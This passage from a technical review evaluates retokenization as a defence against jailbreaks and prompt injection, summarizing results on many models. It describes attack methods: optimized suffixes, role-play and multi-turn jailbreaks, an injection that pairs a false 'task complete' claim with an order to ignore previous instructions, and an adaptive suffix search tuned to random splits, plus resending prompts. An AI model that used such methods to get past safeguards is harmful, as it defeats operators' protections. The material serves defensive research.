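This explanation requires the suffix to mean something to the model. Most of it looks like gibberish to a person, but the suffix that Jain and colleagues print includes whole words related to what the attacker wants, such as "instruct" and "tutorial". Mu and colleagues found that words with clear meanings tended to receive higher weights than punctuation marks and function words such as "the" and "of". They also cite Duan and colleagues' finding that models filter out the noise in unnatural text and attend mainly to the tokens that carry its meaning.

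The words with clear meanings are often long, so BPE-dropout at *p* = 0.4 nearly always breaks their tokens, but the model may still recognize the words. However, re-splitting removed about 70% of the suffix's effect on Guanaco. It would hardly have weakened the attack if the suffix worked only through its readable words, so the exact tokens must matter too.

In their original work, Zou and colleagues found that suffixes tuned on one model could sometimes jailbreak others, which gives some support to the idea that the text matters. A model with a different vocabulary receives the same text as different tokens, so a suffix that still works there does not depend entirely on its original split. Such transfer is unreliable, as Falcon shows.

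A string of broken gibberish might weaken refusals regardless of what it contains. Researchers could test this by attaching random text of the same length and re-splitting it in the same way. If the models answered about as many harmful requests as they did with the re-split optimized suffix, the suffix's remaining effect would have little to do with what the search found. Comparing against unattacked requests cannot settle this, because those prompts contain no gibberish.

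Editing the text doesn't separate these explanations either, because it changes the tokens too. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* notes that dropping part of a prompt at random, or inserting, swapping or changing characters, can also reduce attack success significantly.

The 2023 results are best explained if a suffix works partly through its exact tokens, which a re-split mostly destroys, and partly through text that the model can still read. The suffix may also be strong enough that losing some of its effect does not always stop the attack. How much the tokens and the readable text each contribute probably differs between models, as it did between Vicuna and Guanaco, but nobody measured this directly in these experiments.

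### Tests on newer small models

Wang and colleagues tested retokenization on 59 open models from 15 families, released between April 2023 and April 2025. The models had between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. The tests used 70 harmful questions and, as in the earlier work, 20-token GCG suffixes from 500 rounds of search. A separate language model judged whether each reply was harmful, which is a stricter standard than checking for refusal phrases.

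Their results look better for the defence than the 2023 results. GCG's success rate, averaged over the 59 models, fell from 52% to 18%. The rate fell on 56 models, stayed the same on one and rose on two. The average for GCG and four similar suffix searches together fell from 45% to 18%.

The picture varies a good deal from model to model:

| Model and release date | With GCG suffix, canonical split | With GCG suffix, re-split | No suffix, canonical split | No suffix, re-split |
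|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, April 2025 | 70% | 13% | 23% | 27% |
| Phi-4-mini, March 2025 | 59% | 19% | 14% | 13% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, February 2025 | 73% | 33% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, September 2024 | 60% | 6% | 27% | 20% |
| Gemma-1.1-2B, March 2024 | 40% | 36% | 24% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-S-1B, April 2024 | 17% | 37% | 21% | 30% |

With 70 questions, each one is worth 1.4 percentage points. On Qwen3-4B, for example, GCG went from 49 successes to nine.

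On at least 35 of these 59 models, re-split requests with a GCG suffix succeeded no more often than re-split requests without one. On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the requests with a suffix succeeded much less often. The broken suffix may have made the request harder to follow.

Gemma-1.1-2B is an exception. The suffix added 16 points to the success rate with the canonical split and still added 13 after the re-split. None of the five MiniCPM models became more than 5 points more compliant when Wang and colleagues added the suffix, so retokenization had almost nothing to disable, as with Falcon in 2023. On one of them, MiniCPM-S-1B, the attack succeeded less often than the plain request before the re-split. Attack success more than doubled after the re-split, but the model also answered more plain requests.

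Some of the improvement on other models came from the re-split confusing them. TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat-v1.0 gave harmful answers to 71% of plain requests with the canonical split but only 21% after a re-split, even though those requests contained no suffix to break. If a re-split makes a small model lose track of the request, a suffix attack will also fail, and the attack success rate counts this the same way as a refusal. The effect is more visible with the stricter judge, which does not count a confused reply as a successful attack just because it lacks an apology.

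It is therefore hard to say why the suffix kept so much more of its effect on Vicuna than on most of the newer models. The newer models may be worse at reading broken text, since nearly all of them are much smaller than Vicuna. The suffixes may also differ. Jain and colleagues tuned theirs on two models at once, which could favour features that both models respond to over quirks of one model's tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues attacked each model using its own internals. The re-splits may differ too. Wang and colleagues describe the method as retokenizing the prompt with alternative schemes, such as "altering boundaries or adding noise", and added noise could change the text as well as the tokens.

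None of the 59 models is close in size or ability to the leading models of 2026. A more capable model might recognize a re-split harmful request more reliably and refuse it. But it might also read the broken suffix better, which would preserve more of the suffix's effect. We can't determine from the results on small models which change would matter more.

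## Attacks that do not depend on particular tokens, and attackers who know the defence

Every test in the previous section used suffixes that an algorithm had tuned token by token. Many jailbreaks are written in ordinary prose, and an attacker who expects retokenization can use one of those or try to tune a suffix that still works after it.

### Why fluent text survives a re-split

A prompt might cast the model as a chemist in a novel who answers every question without hesitation. If the model complies, it does so because it interprets the scene correctly and treats the harmful request as part of the story. BPE-dropout might split "character" into *char*, *act* and *er*, but the model can usually still recognise the word, so the scene keeps its meaning. Such prompts also tend to be repetitive, and may use several sentences each to describe the story, the speakers, the absence of rules and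 the form of the answer, so the model can misread a few words and still follow the rest.

A higher dropout rate doesn't solve this, because a rate that makes the scene unreadable would make an honest user's question unreadable too.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak semantic if it is fluent and contains no short run of tokens whose removal would make it fail. They tested six defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts they collected from more than 40 public sources. Retokenization was not among the six defences, but Erase-and-Check was, and it targets the same kind of removable string that retokenization is meant to break up. It deletes text from the end of a prompt and passes the shortened versions to a safety filter, which should detect the harmful request once an attached suffix is gone.

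Pratap and colleagues let the defence delete up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. The 50% limit averaged 198 tokens, ten times the length of a typical optimized suffix. These attacks had no harmful ending to remove, and their average success rate was 13.16% at all three settings. For each prompt, the filter classified every shortened version the same way, either all safe or all unsafe.

An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, each harmless by itself. Four of the six models tested refused all 100 single-message prompts, but in four-turn conversations they gave harmful answers between 5.0% and 75.7% of the time, even with a conversation monitor in place. Re-splitting each message would leave all of its content intact, and the harm comes from the messages in combination.

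Fluent text can still depend on its exact tokens. Some algorithms search for readable prompts, and a search that compares many wordings may favour one that works partly because of how it is split into tokens. Retokenization should therefore weaken some fluent attacks more than others.

### Six attacks on two models

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, tested retokenization as a point of comparison for a defence of their own. They used BPE-dropout at a rate of 0.2 on Vicuna and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, against six attacks:

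- GCG, which searches for a suffix.
- AutoDAN, which mutates and recombines readable prompts and keeps the ones that work best.
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.
- DeepInception, a fixed template that nests the request inside a fictional scene.
- SAP30, a set of attack prompts, including role-plays, from a partly automated process.
- A collection of 77 jailbreak templates from the internet, each tried with two harmful requests.

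They measured the results in two ways. One was the share of replies that contained no refusal phrase, which they report as the attack success rate. The other was a harm score from GPT-4, between 1 (harmless) and 5 (extremely harmful). They added the score because a model may neither refuse nor help, but wander off topic. In the table, each arrow runs from the canonical split to the re-split:

| Attack | Vicuna, no refusal | Vicuna, harm | Llama 2, no refusal | Llama 2, harm |
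|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 30% | 1.34 → 1.58 | 0% → 0% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| GCG | 100% → 42% | 4.70 → 1.58 | 32% → 2% | 2.48 → 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 76% | 4.92 → 2.62 | 2% → 10% | 1.08 → 1.14 |
| PAIR | 88% → 76% | 4.66 → 3.76 | 18% → 20% | 1.18 → 1.16 |
| DeepInception | 100% → 100% | 3.62 → 3.16 | 10% → 40% | 1.18 → 1.16 |
| SAP30 | 83% → 72% | 4.18 → 3.80 | 0% → 5% | 1.00 → 1.01 |
| Internet templates | 40% → 53% | 3.63 → 2.58 | 0% → 3% | 1.06 → 1.03 |

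The defence clearly worked against GCG. On Vicuna, it lowered the harm score for requests with a suffix to 1.58, the same as for retokenized requests without any attack, so by this measure the broken suffix added no harm. The refusal count is less favourable, because Vicuna did not refuse 42% of attacked requests, compared with 30% of plain ones.

Among the fluent attacks on Vicuna, AutoDAN weakened the most under retokenization. The lowest possible harm score is 1, and retokenization removed 84% of the distance to 1 for GCG, 59% for AutoDAN, 40% for the internet templates, 25% for PAIR, 18% for DeepInception and 12% for SAP30. AutoDAN's large drop fits the idea that its search had settled on wording that suited Vicuna's tokens. PAIR also searches, but it has a language model propose new framings, which would carry over to a new split more easily. This doesn't explain the result for the templates,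 which nobody tuned to Vicuna's tokens.

The two measures also gave conflicting results on the templates. Vicuna refused them less often after the re-split, yet its replies were less harmful. It may have misunderstood some prompts and written something harmless without a refusal phrase.

Something similar must have happened with DeepInception on Llama 2. Retokenization raised the share of replies without a refusal from 10% to 40%, but the average harm score stayed at about 1.16 out of 5. Even if all of the harm came from that 40%, those replies would average only 1.4, so the attack was still not useful. GCG was the only attack that had achieved much against Llama 2 without the defence, so these tests provide little evidence of whether retokenization can stop a fluent attack on that model.

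### The same dropout rate with a different judge

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HSF*, ran a comparable test, also with Llama 2 and BPE-dropout at 0.2. They added Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training. They judged replies with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, because counting refusal phrases had flagged too many harmless replies as successful attacks.

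Three of the attacks are new here. GPTFuzz mutates handwritten templates. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and hides it in another task, such as improving a piece of code. ICA precedes the request with an example in which an assistant answers a harmful question. Each attack used 100 requests.

| Attack | Mistral, unsafe replies | Llama 2, unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% → 65% | 0% → 6% |
| GCG | 80% → 70% | 38% → 9% |
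| AutoDAN | 98% → 72% | 10% → 19% |
| GPTFuzz | 88% → 58% | 30% → 31% |
| ReNeLLM | 84% → 47% | 20% → 49% |
| DeepInception | 67% → 48% | 44% → 53% |
| ICA | 56% → 82% | 0% → 0% |

On Llama 2, as expected, retokenization removed most of GCG's success but did not reduce the success of any fluent attack. ReNeLLM's success rate more than doubled, which is too large a change to attribute to chance with 100 requests. The rates for AutoDAN and DeepInception each rose by nine percentage points, which could be noise.

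On Mistral, the defence seems to have done the reverse, lowering ReNeLLM's success rate by 37 points and GCG's by only ten. Mistral answered 77% of harmful requests with no attack (first row), and GCG's suffix added only three points, so the defence had little effect to remove, as with Falcon in the 2023 tests. It's harder to say why four fluent attacks fell by 19 points or more. The rate for plain harmful requests also fell, by 12 points, so part of the decline is unrelated to jailbreaks. Mistral may have refused more often, or it may have misread the prompts and written replies too confused for Llama Guard to flag.

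ICA rose instead, from 56% to 82%. With the canonical split, Mistral complied less often when the ICA example came before the request than when the request appeared alone. The example may have made the harmful intent more obvious, and the re-split may have obscured it again, but Qian and colleagues did not examine this.

The two studies report different results for DeepInception on Llama 2. Xu and colleagues found replies that were close to harmless, while Llama Guard flagged about half of the replies in the later study. The studies used different judges, and their setups may also have differed. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 2 a system prompt that told it not to produce harmful content, and they note that system prompts can strongly affect both attacks and defences. It remains unclear how much retokenization helps against a fluent attack on Llama 2, but both studies show that it doesn't protect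 dependably against one.

Retokenization also failed against Jiang and colleagues' ASCII-art attack. The attack's average success rate stayed at 52%, and its success rate rose on three of the five models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the spaces added by retokenization caused these rises, but this explanation is untested.

### Instructions hidden in a document

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an application passes to a model. A job applicant might add white text to a CV telling the model to report that the applicant is qualified. The attacker tries to replace the application's task with their own. The attacker's task need not be harmful in itself, so refusal training may not apply.

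Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, extended retokenization to prompt injection. They retokenized only the outside material, not the application's own instructions. Their strongest attack was readable text made up of a false statement that the task was complete, an order to ignore previous instructions, and then the attacker's task. They tested GPT-4 on 49 combinations, using each of seven tasks as both the application's task and the attacker's.

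The attack figures below measure how well GPT-4 carried out the attacker's task, and the clean figures measure how well it did the application's own task with no attack. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Application's task | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentences | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Grammar correction | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
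| Hate detection | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Logical inference | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Spam detection | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Summarization | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

GPT-4 averaged 0.76 on the attacker's tasks when asked to do them directly, so without a defence the attack worked almost perfectly. The defence cut the attack's score by nearly half, a bigger effect than most fluent jailbreaks showed. This may be partly because the defence re-split the attacker's instructions but not the application's, which could make the model more likely to follow the application's. A re-split jailbreak has no intact competing instruction beside it, except perhaps the system prompt.

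The loss on clean tasks averaged 0.06, most of it in spam detection and summarization. The summarization loss may not be specific to retokenization, because the four other preventive methods in the benchmark also lowered that score to between 0.22 and 0.24. The spam detection loss is more likely to be specific, since that score fell by 0.21 with retokenization and by no more than 0.06 with any of the others. Retokenization may obscure the odd spellings, numbers and web addresses that often distinguish spam.

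It is not clear what Liu and colleagues implemented. They call the method BPE-dropout, but their discussion of the results says it "randomly selects tokens in the data to be dropped", and BPE-dropout doesn't delete any text. If their software deleted tokens, it removed parts of both the hidden instruction and the honest text. They also sent GPT-4 its input as text, so they could not have re-split it at the token level. The results show that some random disturbance of the outside material weakened the attack, but not how much BPE-dropout alone would have weakened it.

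### Evidence from random changes to characters

In 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested larger and newer models, but the defence they tested that was closest to retokenization was SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. They used ten copies and changed 10% of the characters. Before looking at the data, they predicted that SmoothLLM would not help against fluent jailbreaks.

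The average attack success rate over the six models went up slightly, from 13.33% to 15.17%, or from 80 successes in 600 to 91. Nearly all of the movement came from three models:

| Model | No defence | Random character changes |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14B | 24% | 38% |
| Granite 4.1, 30B | 56% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 0% | 4% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% |

Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise preserved the attack's meaning but damaged the surface features of the text that the model had learned to respond to with a refusal. A strongly trained model still refuses, but a borderline one may answer. If they are right, more noise should make borderline models even more likely to answer, but they did not test this.

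The increase on Phi-4 is the main evidence for a harmful effect, and it is not very strong. Its p-value is about 0.03, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The study tested 30 model-defence pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons, so we would expect about one such result by chance. The fall on Granite could easily be chance too.

Random character changes did not reliably stop fluent jailbreaks, even on models several times larger than Vicuna. These changes usually alter the tokens of the affected words too, so the lack of benefit carries over to retokenization. Retokenization might also weaken refusals, but this is only a hypothesis. BPE-dropout keeps every word correctly spelled, is usually used without a vote, and may split far more than a tenth of the words, so it could weaken refusals either less or more than misspellings do.

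Another 2026 study, *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues), points in the opposite direction. It inserted punctuation marks into prompts, using an algorithm that learned from 230 training prompts which marks to insert and where. Across 33 open models and 22 kinds of attack, the average compliance score fell from 6.65 to 4.48 out of 10, and the share of replies scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Many of these attacks were readable prompts, so small disturbances can evidently weaken some attacks that contain no gibberish.

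A random re-split may not work as well. The algorithm learned its rule from examples of the same 22 kinds of attack it was tested on, whereas BPE-dropout uses no information about attacks. Some of the largest gains were against requests in cipher, where a stray mark can spoil the decoding. A reply that missed the point entirely scored 0, so confused replies also counted as safe. Confusion was rare on short, harmless questions, where the average quality score fell only from 8.62 to 8.35, but jailbreak prompts are often longer and more intricate. Reš and colleagues did not compare their method with retokenization and list that comparison as future work.

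### What a better-informed attacker can do

None of the attacks in the tables above were designed with the defence in mind. Reš and colleagues distinguish attackers who don't know that a defence exists, those who know that one is active but not its details, and those who know exactly how it works. They tested only the first kind and claim no protection against the third. With BPE-dropout, even an attacker who has the code and the dropout rate can't know which random split the next prompt will get.

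An attacker who knows only that the defender uses retokenization can still pick the attack that suffers least from it. The two sets of results with p = 0.2 show roughly what this is worth:

| Model and measure | Strongest attack, canonical split | Strongest attack, re-split |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, harm score | AutoDAN, 4.92 | SAP30, 3.80 |
| Llama 2, harm score | GCG, 2.48 | PAIR and DeepInception, 1.16 |
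| Mistral, unsafe replies | AutoDAN, 98% | ICA, 82% |
| Llama 2, unsafe replies | DeepInception, 44% | DeepInception, 53% |

On Vicuna, the defence lowered GCG's harm score by 3.12 points, but an attacker who could choose among the six attacks would have lost only 1.12 points. On Llama 2, the two studies' results differ again. No fluent attack could replace GCG in the tests by Xu and colleagues, whereas a fluent attack was the strongest from the start in those by Qian and colleagues, so breaking suffixes made no difference to the worst case there.

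#### The 2023 attempt

An attacker may prefer to keep using suffixes, since a program can produce them automatically. Jain and colleagues tried to get around their own defence by building the attacking string from pieces so short that BPE-dropout had little left to split. At a dropout rate of 0.4, this string did no better on Vicuna and Guanaco than the original suffix, which had succeeded 52% of the time on both.

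This was a weak test of the defence, because using only short pieces protected the string from being broken up but also left the search far fewer strings to choose from. Vicuna and Guanaco have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, enough for about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens. With only the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, there are about 10⁴⁰. Both sets are far too large to search completely, but the smaller one leaves out every whole word and every long fragment, including the readable words that seem to have helped the original suffix. A string built this way could do poorly because it was a bad attack, even if retokenization hardly changed how it was split.

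The search also did not account for random splits. BPE-dropout re-splits the harmful request in front of the string as well, so even a string that keeps its original tokens can fail, because it now follows a tokenization of the request that was not used in the search.

#### Tuning an attack to random splits

A serious attempt would build the randomness into the search, by scoring each suffix on its average over many possible splits instead of on one:

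average loss = E[−log P(*t* | *z*)]

Here *z* is a random split of the whole prompt (request and suffix together), *t* is the agreeing opening as before, and E is the average over draws of *z*. The attacker is using the idea behind Kudo's training method.

The change matters because the two scores can rank suffixes in opposite order. Suppose that suffix A makes the agreeing opening 90% likely under the canonical split but only 1% likely under a typical re-split, while suffix B makes it 40% likely under any split. Ordinary GCG scores only the canonical split, where A's loss is 0.1 and B's is 0.9, so it would discard B. Averaged over re-splits, A's loss is about 4.6 and B's is still 0.9, so B is the kind of suffix that could beat the defence.

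These experiments don't show whether suffixes like B exist or how hard they are to find. Scoring each candidate on ten splits would take about ten times the computing. But half of the ordinary suffixes survived a re-split at 0.4 without any such tuning, which suggests that a search would have something to build on. Reš and colleagues report that adaptive attacks have mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against SmoothLLM, a similar defence that also relies on randomness.

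#### What a proper test would measure

The test would mainly measure how often a suffix tuned in this way succeeds on new random splits that were not used in the search. This success rate should be compared with those of the ordinary suffix, the plain request, and a random string of the same length, all at the same dropout rate and with the same judge. Running the tuned suffix without the defence would show whether making it more robust had also made it weaker. A longer search may find a better suffix, so a defence that holds after 500 rounds of search may not hold after 5,000. The test should therefore report success rates at several computing budgets.

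The test should also count repeated attempts. Jain and colleagues averaged over four runs, which is the right way to estimate how often a single attempt works. But an attacker can send the same prompt again and get a new split each time. If a prompt gets through on 10% of splits, and the splits are drawn independently, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. An average success rate over many requests doesn't show how much retrying helps. A rate of 50% could mean that half of the requests always work and the other half never do, so retrying is pointless. It could also mean that every request works half the time, so ten attempts almost always produce at least one success.

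A defender could compute the random choices from the prompt itself, so that resending the same text always gives the same split. The attacker could still get a new split by changing a word or adding a comma. Limits on repeated, similar requests would help more, but they are a separate defence, so a test of retokenization should report results with and without them.

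## How a new split changes what the model understands

Token-level retokenization replaces [low, est] with [lo, w, est] but leaves the text "lowest" unchanged, so the correct answer to the prompt stays the same. If the model then answers a different question, the change in meaning comes from what it computes from the tokens. Text-level retokenization also changes the text itself, so token-level experiments give the clearest evidence of how a new split affects what the model understands.

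Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, put the ideal into a formula. A model is invariant to tokenization if

f(*t*₁) ≈ f(*t*₂)

for any two tokenizations *t*₁ and *t*₂ of the same text, where f is the model's output. Standard training doesn't enforce this. Models come surprisingly close anyway, but how close depends on the model, the task and the language.

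### Scores on re-split questions

Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks. They presented the questions in their canonical split, in random finer splits from the uniform sampler described earlier, and as single characters. For each benchmark they divided the re-split score by the canonical score, then averaged the results:

| Model | Score kept, random split | Score kept, single characters |
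|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did better on canonical prompts also kept more of their scores. Losses varied a good deal between tasks, though. In the next table, each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with the canonical split, a random split and single characters:

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
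|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 94.4 → 92.2 → 90.8 | 91.3 → 78.7 → 69.8 | 85.4 → 48.4 → 36.4 |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 71.7 → 68.0 → 64.4 | 68.2 → 56.6 → 44.2 | 59.5 → 43.2 → 30.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.3 → 81.2 → 78.8 | 82.0 → 70.3 → 66.0 | 73.9 → 50.8 → 38.1 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 72.4 → 55.6 → 45.8 | 74.4 → 65.0 → 61.4 | 72.4 → 63.8 → 53.4 |
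| DROP (questions about a passage) | 88.2 → 87.4 → 88.2 | 88.8 → 88.2 → 83.8 | 77.0 → 71.4 → 69.4 |

Qwen, otherwise the steadiest model, had its largest drop on Winograd. In a typical item in this kind of test, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the model must say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer, so a model that misreads a single word can get the item wrong. That can't fully explain Qwen's drop, because Llama and OLMo lost only about half as many points on the same items.

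The share of its score that a model keeps can overstate what it still understands. Each Winograd item has two options, so guessing earns 50%. Qwen kept 77% of its score with random splits, but guessing every answer would have kept 69%. Qwen's margin over guessing fell from 22.4 points to 5.6, which means it lost three quarters of the ability that the test measures.

Scores on DROP barely fell. Its questions come with a passage that contains the facts, which may give a model several chances to identify a broken word. But BoolQ also supplies a passage, and Llama lost 19.2 points on it. The answer format may explain part of the difference. BoolQ accepts only true or false, and Zheng and colleagues told the models to answer such questions without reasoning. On DROP, a model writes its answer out. Models write in canonical tokens even after an unusually split prompt, so Zheng and colleagues suggest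 that a longer answer gives them familiar text to work from. All three models kept slightly more of their scores on short-answer tests than on multiple-choice ones. Ghosh and Jyothi did not find the same advantage, as their versions of Qwen and Llama lost the most on a short-answer mathematics test.

Finer splits generally hurt comprehension more. Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout at rates from 0.1 to 0.9, grouped the results by length ratio, and found that scores tended to fall as the splits made prompts longer. A defender who raises the dropout rate to break up more of a jailbreak suffix should expect the model to understand prompts less well.

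### A correct word that looks misspelled

Benchmark scores measure how often a re-split prompt leads to a wrong answer, but they don't show what the model took the words to be. Zheng and colleagues examined this in Llama-3.1-8B using 500 common English words.

In one test, the model had to repeat a word and correct any typos in it. The word was split into single characters, and the chat version of Llama repeated it correctly 92.0% of the time. In the other test, the model had to pick which of two words was misspelled. One was a correctly spelled word, such as "farmer", split into characters. The other was the same word with one letter added, removed or replaced, such as "farme", in its canonical split. The chat model chose correctly 55.8% of the time over 500 words, which is probably slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

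The model could therefore usually work out which word the pieces spelled, but it could hardly tell a correctly spelled word in pieces from a real typo. The first test included an instruction to correct typos, so a model could pass by mistaking "farmer" for a misspelling and repairing it, and the 92% doesn't show that the model recognized the words as correctly spelled.

In training text, small tokens where a common word would fit are a fairly reliable sign of a typo, because the tokenizer breaks up misspelled words. Retokenization breaks correctly spelled words into small tokens too, so the model can mistake them for typos.

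#### Why base models reply with nonsense

The base version of Llama, which had no training as a chat assistant, did about as well on both word tests, scoring 90.8% for repeating words and 48.2% for spotting misspellings. But when Zheng and colleagues gave base models whole instructions split into characters, at most 32% of the words in the output appeared on a list of 10,000 common English words. One base model still evidently understood some of the prompt. Asked for a recipe by a user who enjoys hosting guests, it began its reply "I aam glade tio hear" and went on, in the same broken spelling, about having guests at home.

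A base model continues a text in the same style, so if the prompt looks full of misspellings, the most likely continuation will also contain many misspellings. A chat model has learned to reply fluently regardless of how the user spells.

To test this explanation, Zheng and colleagues trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on instructions and replies in several formats. With the normal format, 79% of the words in its output were on the list. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout also worked. When they removed all formatting between instruction and reply, the share fell to 7%. When they kept the formatting but filled it with ordinary passages cut in two, the share was only 18%. The model seems to need both a clear boundary between the turns and training in answering someone else's text instead of continuing it.

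A chat model defended by retokenization will normally reply fluently even when it has misread the prompt, so users will find the misreading harder to notice than if the reply were gibberish.

### How a network puts words back together

The vectors for *l*, *o* and *w* don't contain the vector for *low*, so the model has to build something like it after it receives the letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for where this happens.

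A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer keeps one vector for every token position and updates it, partly through attention, which brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions. Yang and colleagues split questions into characters and compared the vector *h* at each position, after each layer, with the model's stored vectors for its vocabulary:

*p* = softmax(*Wh*)

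Here *W* holds the stored vectors, *Wh* scores how well each one matches *h*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They took the five most probable vocabulary entries at every position. A canonical token counted as recovered if it was among them anywhere in the text:

recovery score = canonical tokens recovered ÷ distinct canonical tokens in the text

If the model receives "lowest" as six letters, attention can bring information about *l* and *o* into the third position. If the vector there matches *low* better than nearly everything else in the vocabulary, the model has recovered *low*, although the input contained no such token. The score counts a match at any position, so it could include some tokens by accident. Yang and colleagues also ran a stricter version, which counted a match only at the token's own letters, and reached the same conclusions.

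They measured three chat models on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Highest recovery score in any layer | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

All three models rebuilt at least half of the canonical tokens. This share is a poor guide to which model copes best, because Qwen rebuilt fewer than Llama but lost far less accuracy. Qwen may represent words in a form that this comparison doesn't detect. How early a model recovers words also seems to matter. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest only in later layers.

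#### Removing the rebuilt words

A recovered word might be a by-product that the model never uses. Yang and colleagues therefore deleted it. At the positions of the word's letters, they subtracted the part of each vector that pointed in the word's direction *w*:

*h* ← *h* − ⟨*h*, *w*⟩*w*

The product ⟨*h*, *w*⟩ measures how much of *h* lies along *w*. Deleting a word meant removing that part of *h* at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell sharply when the deletion began in the early layers and hardly changed when it began late. On Llama, most of the damage came from deleting the quarter of the words that the model recovered early. The many words it recovered later were largely unnecessary for the answer. The network apparently needs the words in its early layers, to interpret the sentence, and needs them much less afterwards.

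Subtracting a direction could also remove other information that lies along it. A second experiment makes that explanation less likely because it interfered with the letters in a different way. Yang and colleagues stopped the letters of each canonical token from exchanging information through attention. Blocking this exchange in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores, and accuracy fell far more when the block began in the early layers than when it began in the late ones.

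Tokens split at random showed recovery patterns much like those of tokens split into single characters, so the mechanism should also work on the mixed pieces that BPE-dropout produces. But longer tokens were generally harder to recover. Qwen recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. Llama recovered 89% and 72%, while Gemma's recovery rate did not fall steadily with length. BPE-dropout splits long tokens most often, so on some models it mostly splits the tokens that the model is worst at recovering.

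Within a model family, larger models lost fewer points on ARC-Easy questions split into characters. Qwen2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 with 3 billion and 2.3 with 7 billion. Gemma 2 lost 33.7 points with 2 billion parameters and 3.5 with 9 billion. If the trend continues, the leading models of 2026 would misread fewer re-split prompts than any model in these experiments. But size is not the only factor, since Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points on the same test.

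### Small cuts with large effects

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured the effect of splitting a single token. They wrote 20 sentences, each with a continuation, and computed the loss of the base version of OLMo-2-7B on each continuation. As in GCG, the loss is the negative logarithm of the continuation's probability. They then split one canonical token into two and measured the loss again, repeating this for all 526 possible splits.

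Most splits changed the loss very little. The median split raised it by 0.11, which makes the continuation about 10% less probable, and 39% of the splits lowered it, meaning the model predicted the continuation slightly better. The worst split raised the loss by 4.02, which makes the continuation 56 times less probable. Among the splits that raised the loss, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total increase.

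Wolf and colleagues also made 20 splits one after another, along 50 random paths for each of 16 sentences. The loss rose for every sentence, but at very different speeds. They divided the variation into three sources:

| Source of the variation in loss | Share |
|---|---|
| A rise common to all sentences | 36% |
| Which sentence it was | 43% |
| Which random path the splits took | 21% |

In nine sentences, each further split did more harm than the last; in four, each did less; and in three there was no clear trend. A dropout rate that is harmless for one user's prompt may therefore seriously damage another's, and the average loss on a benchmark doesn't show which prompts are affected. The tests used short constructed sentences and a base model, so the exact proportions may not carry over to a chat assistant.

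#### The same question, a different answer

BPE-dropout draws a new split each time, so the same prompt can also get different answers on different runs. Jain, Day and Can (2026) isolated this effect in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* by having the model always choose its most probable next token. The same token sequence then always gives the same reply, so any difference between replies comes from the split alone.

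In one experiment, the text of each problem was randomly split into tokens in several different ways, and the problem counted as solved if at least one split led to a correct solution. The success rate of OLMo-2-7B rose steadily with the number of splits on both mathematics and programming problems, so for many problems, whether the model answered correctly depended on the split.

Re-splitting can help someone who can check each solution and keep the right one, and in this way it solved some programming problems that ordinary repeated sampling missed. A defender doesn't get this benefit, because the defence gives the user only one reply to one split. On average, re-splitting the programming problems led to more failures than leaving them in their canonical split, and to more than the random typos that Jain, Day and Can put into them. The two disturbances aren't directly comparable in strength,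 but changing the tokens without changing the visible text can evidently do at least as much harm as visible mistakes.

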